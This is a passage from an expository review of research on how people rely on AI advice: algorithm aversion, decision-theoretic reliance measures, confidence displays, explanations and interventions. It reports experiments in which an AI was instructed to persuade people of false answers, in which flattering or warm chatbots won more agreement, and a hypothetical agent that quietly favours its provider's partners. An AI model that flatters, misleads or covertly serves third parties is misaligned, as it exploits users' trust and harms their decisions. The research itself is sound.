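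### Relying too much or choosing badly

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes between judging people's reliance on advice by its outcome and judging it by whether their strategy was sensible. Judging by outcome can be unfair. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, a person is right half the time, and the person has no way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The person should follow the AI every time, and doing so is not a mistake even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

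Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the second idea into a measure. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Omar and the AI disagreed on 40 questions, and he chose the AI's answer on 30 of them, so his reliance level is 75%.

They then compare the person's actual score, B, with three others:

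- The baseline, R₀, is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. For Omar this is the AI's 80.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers on each question, using all the information available. It is 90 if that information always reveals who is right.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. This is also 90 for Omar, because following the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements is the ideal rate.

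Guo and colleagues use these scores to divide a person's losses into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Omar's reliance loss is zero. His discrimination loss is (90 − 78) / (90 − 80) = 1.2, which is above 1 because he did worse than the baseline. If he had followed the AI every time, he would have scored 80, with a discrimination loss of zero and a reliance loss of 1.

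Both measures are in units of lost score, so they exclude differences in reliance that don't affect results. For example, if a person and an AI are both guessing, it doesn't matter whether the person follows the AI.

The example also shows that a reliance loss of zero can be misleading. Omar followed the AI at the ideal rate and scored 78, but he would have scored 80 by overrelying on it completely. A rate of 75% is ideal only for someone who can tell which disagreements the AI is right about. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that if none of an AI's errors follow a detectable pattern, people should always follow the AI when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse.

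The benchmark of 90 is uncertain for the same reason. If the questions and advice contained no clue about who was right, even an ideal decision-maker would score only 80. In real experiments the benchmark may lie in between, and researchers have to estimate it. When every question is different, as with hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating the right choice as knowable in every case, and a lower limit by grouping similar questions.

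Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI, and suspected that the AI's explanations had made people overrely on it. Guo and colleagues agreed that people relied on the AI too much, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more sceptical would not have addressed the main problem.

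In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The third experiment, by Lai and Tan, used hotel reviews and an AI that was consistently better than the participants. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using the participants' judgments as well as the AI's, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI together do better than the AI alone.

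Guo and colleagues' method works only when people choose between their own answer and the AI's. It doesn't cover what Ruth does when she keeps half of a draft and rewrites the rest.

### Why studies are hard to compare

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They kept 22 of 729 search results, and these papers used different measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, thirteen reported overreliance, eight reported underreliance, and about ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios.

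Even "overreliance" has different meanings. Ten of the papers took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, on which people overrely whenever they end up with the AI's wrong answer, even if they had the same answer before seeing the advice. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues in counting only cases where the AI led someone away from a right answer. Two looked at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed people's decisions.

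The two approaches give different figures for Omar's overreliance and underreliance. On the traditional view, his overreliance is 80%, because he ended up wrong on 16 of the 20 questions that the AI got wrong. On Schemmer and colleagues' approach it is 60%, because he had first got ten of those questions right and followed the AI's bad advice on six of them. He also rejected six pieces of good advice. His underreliance is therefore 7.5% on the traditional view, which counts all 80 questions that the AI got right, and 20% on Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only the 30 that the AI got right and he first got wrong. A reader comparing two papers that used different approaches could easily mistake this for a difference between two groups of people.

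Most of the research also comes from situations unlike Ruth's. Twenty of the 22 papers tested novices, often recruited online for tasks in which they had no personal stake. Seven used a simulated AI. Researchers mostly measured one-off encounters, so they learned little about how reliance changes over months of use. They also mostly set questions with one right answer, whereas there are many good ways to reply to a bride's mother.

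Trust in delegated agents is also difficult to measure, because the two ratios require a person to answer first and then accept or reject the advice. Ruth doesn't write her own reply before her agent drafts one, and if the agent sends messages without asking, she has no chance to reject them. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people who delegate a task have to accept or reject the system as a whole.

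She can still measure its trustworthiness by checking a sample of its work against what she wanted. If she checked 100 flour orders and found five mistakes, her best estimate of q would be 0.05. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could easily be 2% or 10%. At 2%, a $2 check would be worthwhile if a mistake would lose her more than $100. At 10%, it would be worthwhile if a mistake would lose her more than $20.

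## How do people decide how much to rely on AI advice?

Hardly anyone will check a hundred of an agent's flour orders before deciding how much to rely on it. People go by what they have available, such as a mistake they remember, how confident an answer sounds, or whether a second chatbot agrees. Psychologists used to disagree about whether people rely on computers too little or too much. People do both, depending largely on whether they find out about the computer's mistakes.

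### Aversion and appreciation

Simple statistical formulas often predict outcomes such as students' success better than experts do, yet people often prefer the expert. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that people give up on an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route to work shrugs it off, but may stop using a satnav that makes the same mistake.

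In the first of five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same prediction from the same facts. Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw the true results, some saw the model's predictions and the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each close prediction.

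Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's predictions and $1.38 by using their own. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen that it was more accurate than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Among people who had seen the model do better than them, the effect wasn't statistically significant in the smaller of two versions of that study, but it was in the repeat with 1,036 people.

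Participants were more forgiving of their own errors than of the model's. In the first study, seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly change their confidence in themselves.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, seems to show the opposite, that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from people. Participants estimated something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, then received advice and could revise their estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The weight given to advice is how far someone moves towards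 it, so a person who guesses 70 kilos, hears 80 and settles on 75 has given it a weight of 50%.

### How both results can be true

Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had never seen the model perform were not averse to it either, and were more confident in it than in themselves. So people seem to expect a lot from an algorithm at first, and to turn against it when they learn that it isn't perfect.

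How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Most of Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model and their own judgement, while Logg's compared an algorithm with other people. When Dietvorst and colleagues instead offered a choice between the model and another participant's predictions, more people chose the model than when the alternative was their own judgement, though the two results come from separate studies.

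Dietvorst's participants also had to accept or reject the model for all ten predictions, while Logg's could move part of the way towards the advice. People may object more to having no say over an algorithm's answer than to its imperfections. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone can also appreciate an algorithm in Logg's sense and still rely on it too little, for example by moving 40% of the way towards its excellent estimate but only 30% of the way towards the same estimate from a stranger.

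Finally, people rely on algorithms less when a task seems subjective. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann reported in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trusted algorithms more with tasks such as analysing data than with those such as recommending a romantic partner. Describing a task as dependent on measurable facts made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. Ruth might therefore believe an agent about how much flour a wedding cake needs, but not about whether the bride would prefer lemon. Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of Logg's participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when predicting romantic attraction.

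### Four experiments with a persuasive AI

The algorithms in those studies only produced a number, whereas a chatbot can explain its answer, reply to objections and continue the conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how people's reliance on a chatbot's advice changes as they get to know it.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother. Students got about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of them with an AI by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, whether or not it was true, and told participants that their adviser might not always be correct.

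The AI established a track record in the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the AI's answer.

| Experiment | Last question | Did participants learn the right answers? | AI always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
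|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | The one they were most confidently right about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | The one they were most confidently right about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | One of those they were surest about | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation, and they relied less on an AI with a bad record. But 61% still followed an AI that had been wrong all four times, even though this group rated it as unreliable. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, because students were so unsure of their original answers. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same thing without learning the right answers, and the AI's record made no difference.

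Those two experiments made persuasion easy by ending on a question that the student knew little about. The third, with 420 students, ended on the question that each student had been most confidently right about, and there the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who chatted with the AI and learned the right answers along the way, 67% followed the AI that had been right before and 21% followed the one that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

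Every student who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one, so the 67% is not a success. Students learned from feedback which AI to believe, and this left those with the good AI much more vulnerable when it finally argued for something false. Believing an adviser with a perfect record is sensible, but it can't protect anyone from that adviser's first mistake.

Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer. Of these, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of the AI's influence therefore came from the conversation, rather than from the label "AI" alone.

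The fourth experiment compared an AI with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for answers the researchers had assigned. All 263 people receiving advice learned the right answers. In the last conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of the people it advised, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

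This doesn't prove that people trust AI more than other people. The human advisers often didn't understand the answer they had to defend, even when it was right. One explained that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". The AI's messages were also about four times as long. A fairer comparison would have used advisers who understood the subject, such as physics teachers.

### When nobody learns the right answer

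People relied heavily on the AI from the beginning, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer. This left little room for a perfect record to increase reliance, although one comparison found an increase from 74% to 90%. Reliance fell when people learned that the AI had been wrong, and this effect was larger and more consistent.

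High initial trust is reasonable if an AI is usually right, and the AI in these experiments was wrong mainly because the researchers had told it to be. But people who start out trusting an AI need some way to discover when they shouldn't. If Ruth's agent orders the wrong flour, she will notice when the sacks arrive. If it advises her to raise her wedding prices and bookings then fall, the cause could be the price, the economy or a new caterer in town. If it tells her that a customer's email was meant as a complaint, she may never know whether it was right. People also tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, where they are least able to notice a mistake.

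Some students noticed mistakes without being told. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with students who got no feedback, its true answers persuaded them 81% of the time and its false ones 48%. But resisting several false answers didn't make them more sceptical of the AI in the last conversation. Dietvorst's participants had lost confidence in a far better adviser, but they had seen the true results next to its predictions, so they knew it had been wrong.

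People who know that an AI is unreliable may not know why. Students who had seen the always-wrong AI fail four times thought it was about as likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them as that it had made honest mistakes. Ruth could likewise mistake an agent that favoured its provider's partners for one that was bad at shopping.

These experiments probably make people look more gullible than they are in daily life, because nobody earned money for a right answer, all five conversations took place in one sitting, and the AI was trying to persuade. People who stand to lose their savings might argue back for longer. But few of them would get the quick, definitive feedback that some of the students got.

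### Length, fluency and confidence

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, including the one it gives. Users don't normally see these probabilities. The researchers compared them with people's estimates, made after reading the model's explanation, of how likely the answer was to be right.

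People's estimates of how likely the model's answers were to be right were further from the truth than the model's own probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people expected too many answers to be right. People were also worse than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 59% or 60% for people's estimates and 50% for guessing.

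The study's design partly explains the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone who expected normal accuracy would have guessed too high. They also used models now several generations old, including GPT-3.5. But a better model's remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot, and could be harder if they were rarer and equally well written.

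In a second round, the researchers varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling whether it was. People also trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", so they do respond to expressions of doubt. But the models' ordinary explanations didn't convey their uncertainty well.

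When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's probabilities, both gaps narrowed. However, people's own final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They had learned that the model's answer was doubtful, but most didn't know enough to find a better one.

Fluent writing can have a similar effect to length. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Sounding reasonable is much weaker evidence of reliability in a language model than in a nervous human witness, who may stumble over a lie, because a model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

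### Warmth and flattery

Yazan and colleagues also ran an experiment on chatbot warmth. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animal was the first to recognise itself in a mirror. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The others got a warm one, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the subject further. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

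The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so the results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that warmth is especially influential when a chatbot is wrong. A simpler reading is that warmth may make people a little more likely to agree with a chatbot whether or not it is right. Warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked an answer or on how many questions they got right.

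An agreeable manner could do more harm where the stakes are higher. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though it gave worse advice.

Jones and colleagues found a stronger association with flattery. They had another AI label the tactics used in more than 3,500 conversations from their four experiments. When the adviser's first message flattered the participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing were about two and a half times as high. The researchers allowed for how the participant had opened the conversation, but flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so they can't be sure it persuaded people. Flattery isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive while using it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

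### People's confidence in themselves

In those experiments, confidence in the right answer was the best protection against being persuaded of a false one. Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% sure, and 60% of those who were 90% sure. Confidence had less effect on people who started out wrong, so it did little to stop them from accepting a correction.

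People's confidence in their own answers is an unreliable guide to when they should overrule an AI. When students and other participants said they were at least 90% sure, they were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had picked questions with tempting wrong answers, so most people's confidence is probably more accurate than this. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics or logic were no harder to mislead on those subjects, but those who enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder to mislead.

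Feeling familiar with a topic may make people worse at judging AI advice about it. In Yazan's experiment, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer about it. Someone who half-remembers something about elephants and mirrors, for example, may think "Asian elephants" sounds right when the correct answer is bottlenose dolphins.

### Who checks the answers?

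Someone who can't judge an answer by reading it can check it elsewhere. Whether people do so seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Of Yazan's 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which doesn't provide an independent check.

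People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones, so they weren't much better at telling the two apart. Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites contradict each other. People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right. But a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the higher accuracy may be due to the sort of person who consults them.

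People who agree to install software that records their browsing may not be typical, and knowing about the recording might make them more diligent. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied behavior outside experiments by using an AI to classify users' replies in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. About 369,000 replies followed an answer that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of these replies, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it. In the rest, they carried on.

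That figure is weak evidence of how often people check, because a user who looked elsewhere and found that the chatbot was right would carry on without mentioning it. Questioning was also uneven. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because people find out quickly if code doesn't run but get no such prompt feedback on a cover letter.

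Biswas and Lin also found that about 32% of the answers used language that invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software that detected appeals to authority was right about two thirds of the time in a small check, and the saved conversations may lack links that users saw on screen. Even so, writing "studies show" is much easier than looking up the studies, and readers who treat the phrase as a source become more confident in the answer without learning of any evidence for it.

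In these conversations, users were only slightly more likely to ask for support after an answer that contained expressions of uncertainty. This doesn't contradict Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants had to rate every answer, because a person can become less sure of an answer without asking about it.

### Experts who relied too little

The clearest exception to this overreliance comes from a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates before the round. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

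The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Together they reached 81.7%. That was better than a team would have done by always picking whichever AI was right, because players sometimes knew things that neither AI did. Teams relied on the AIs slightly too little. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

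The AIs' confidence scores were almost useless when players and AIs disagreed. On one question, the players correctly answered "nitrogen". One AI agreed with 87% confidence, while the other answered "carbon" with 93%. Different people had built the AIs, so their scores weren't necessarily comparable. Teams that went by the scores when revising an answer were right only 52.3% of the time.

Players relied mostly on agreement between answers. It was the reason for 54.8% of their decisions when they revised an answer, ahead of their own knowledge at 35%. Agreement is often good evidence, but it also led teams to miss correct answers or abandon ones they already had. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time,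 compared with the usual 1.7%.

Two AIs that agree may also be less independent than they look. The 16 AIs in the tournament used a small number of underlying models, sometimes several at once. If Ruth asks two chatbots about a tax rule and both run on the same model, the second answer does little to confirm the first.

In another part of the game, players and AIs raced to answer first, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. After the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. This reaction fits Dietvorst's findings, but muting gained points for eight of the nine teams. Teams muted an AI too late in 73% of cases, which is overreliance. Underreliance was a rarer but larger mistake. Teams muted an AI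 too early in 18% of cases, by almost ten questions out of twenty when they did.

### Why the quiz players did better

The tournament's low error rates aren't directly comparable with those of Jones and colleagues. Gor's 1.7% includes questions on which both AIs confirmed the team's correct answer, so neither could have misled the team. Jones's 67% and 21% come only from conversations in which an AI argued for a wrong answer against someone who had the right one. The tournament's figure would therefore be lower even if quiz players and students were equally gullible.

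The situations also differed. The players were experts in the kind of question they were answering, could argue with one another, and had a second AI to compare with the first. Nobody had instructed the AIs to defend a false answer. The players also learned from experience. When their two AIs disagreed, the rate at which they picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

Gor and colleagues didn't vary these conditions separately, so it's unclear from their study which mattered most. Experts don't always use advice well. Some of the strongest quiz teams relied on the AIs too little, and Logg and her colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made the professionals' estimates less accurate.

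The same person can be in either situation. When Ruth's agent suggests quantities for a wedding cake, she is like a quiz player. She already has a number in mind and will soon see whether the cake feeds everyone, so her main risk is dismissing a good suggestion because she has always done it her own way. When she asks it whether a clause in her lease is enforceable, she is more like the students who never learned the right answers, and a long, friendly and confident reply should do very little to reassure her.

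## What helps people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong?

Ruth still has to decide whether to believe the chatbot about her lease. Designers have tried to help people in her position by having the AI explain its answer, cite sources, indicate when it is uncertain, or hold its answer back until the person has thought about the question. Most of these methods change how much people rely on AI overall, but few make people much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

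### Explanations

An AI's explanation is supposed to help people see when not to trust its answer, just as a step that makes no sense in a pupil's maths homework tells the teacher not to trust the result. Early experiments seemed to support this, because people made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people. Anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have improved their results, and letting the AI decide alone would have improved them further.

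Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. In one task, participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone got 82% right, and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and a confidence score got 89%, better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted the words its answer was based on, people got 88%. The highlights made them more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right, which helped when the AI was right and hurt about as much when it was wrong.

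Few participants seem to have used the explanations as intended. In a sample of written comments, 29 people said the explanations had helped them read faster, and 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers also had the AI explain both possible answers when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve; even when people are right to doubt the AI, they still have to find the right answer themselves.

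Language models usually explain their answers unprompted. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people's reliance on them in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

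| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer without making them less likely to accept a right one.

The best format depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta, sources alone gave the highest accuracy, about 53%. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted to each format as they did here, they would get about 74% right with explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone, and 63% with bare answers. They would get 90% right by always agreeing with the AI, so with a good AI the larger danger is rejecting right answers.

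### Sources and contradictions

A source makes an answer easier to check, but people still have to open it. In Kim's study, 189 participants never clicked a link. By contrast, when Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, about 95% said they checked at least some of the AI's answers.

Opening a source roughly doubled the time people spent on a question, from one minute to two. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of that gap may be due to differences between people who open sources and people who don't.

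Kim and colleagues found that all the links in their study were real and relevant, and that the pages tended to be accurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were irrelevant or invented, though their trust typically fell once they checked. A list of links can therefore make a bad answer more convincing to people who don't open them.

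People agreed with 83% of Theta's wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed with 70% when the explanation contained a contradiction. For example, Theta's answer to one question was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Simple arithmetic shows that the share is roughly half. Only three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference in agreement could partly reflect those particular questions.

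Ruth can look for contradictions by asking about her lease again in a new conversation, since language models often change their answers when someone repeats or challenges a question. She should be suspicious if the answer changes, but she learns less if it stays the same, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

### Saying how sure the AI is

People pay close attention to expressions of doubt when they have little other information. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on a model's answer or look it up. They relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's".

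Labels on a full answer have much less effect. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers included a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence to indicate high or low confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They trusted the chatbot slightly more when it used labels than when it used percentages. The researchers put high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment shows how people react to each format, but not which would help them if the confidence were accurate.

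The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked: "So I wouldn't need to do that."

When an AI gives its confidence as a number, people can make a rule for when to trust it. One of Bansal's participants wrote of an AI called Marvin, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." This rule is sensible if answers marked 85% are right about 85% of the time. But language models often state figures that are too high, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the figure reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

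Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested realistic scores of this kind in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlights on the words the model was least sure of.

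None of the scores made people more accurate. The highlights increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people check less often. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%. The researchers suspect that people treated the detailed display as a substitute for checking. If so, they made the same mistake as the interviewee who thought the AI had double-checked.

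### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. An AI that was right three quarters of the time suggested an answer and explained it. Depending on the cognitive forcing version, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

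When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing versions. The share who chose the right ingredient was 8% with immediate advice and 27% with forcing. People with no AI got 49% of these questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Accuracy across all the questions was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since people did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. They also found the forcing versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking and other people improved about equally at spotting the ingredient to replace, but only the first group improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement.

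### Why less overreliance can leave people no better off

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways to help people rely on language models appropriately in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* Their 400 participants answered two questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw ordinary advice. Others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

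The next table covers the law-school questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 percentage points, but people also followed correct advice 14 points less often. The second drop could be due to chance. If it is real, highlighting mostly made people more reluctant to take any advice.

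Whether this reluctance helps depends on how often the AI is right in these disagreements. If its advice were right in half of them, people with highlighting would choose correctly 57% of the time and people with ordinary advice 55%. If it were right in 90%, the figures would be 53% and 64%. A new feature could therefore cut overreliance by a third and still lead people to make worse decisions.

The reminder was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. This is surprising, since the same reminder appeared under every answer and didn't indicate which were wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to read more carefully. But it didn't significantly improve the balance in the jar task, and with so many comparisons, one success could easily be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026),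 a review of such research, describes an experiment in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how medical students used its advice. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning they see every day.

In the jar task, people given implied answers had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Relative to their first attempt, they spent almost twice as long on the advice as people who were given the number. Many skipped the last step, and the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%.

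Results from other experiments are just as mixed. Among those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, a remedy improved appropriate reliance in seven, made it worse in five, and had no clear effect in six.

### Learning where a system fails

A warning about the specific answers to doubt should help more than a general warning about all of them. Blanchard and colleagues think this approach is promising, mainly because of an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Participants used an AI to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify satellite images and pictures of birds. Those who also read descriptions of the kinds of cases the AI tended to get wrong became better at catching its errors and relying on it appropriately.

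If Ruth knew that her agent often misread handwritten invoices, she could check those and skip the printed ones. But somebody has to discover the pattern first, and a model update could change it.

People can also learn from feedback on their own decisions, but they may learn only how much to rely on an AI overall. Bansal's participants were told after every answer whether they were right. One person stopped taking advice from the AI, Marvin, after two mistakes. Another had made several mistakes alone and "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time." Neither had learned to recognise a bad recommendation. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues similarly learned from feedback to believe an AI that then misled them.

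Ruth would probably learn more from feedback if she sorted it by type of task. If she noted which mistakes came from new price lists, which from repeat orders and which from scaled-up recipes, she would eventually have the kind of description that helped Cabrera's participants. This would take months, though, and it wouldn't work for advice whose results she never sees.

### When a person with AI beats both

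Even a remedy that works may leave people worse off than letting the AI decide alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

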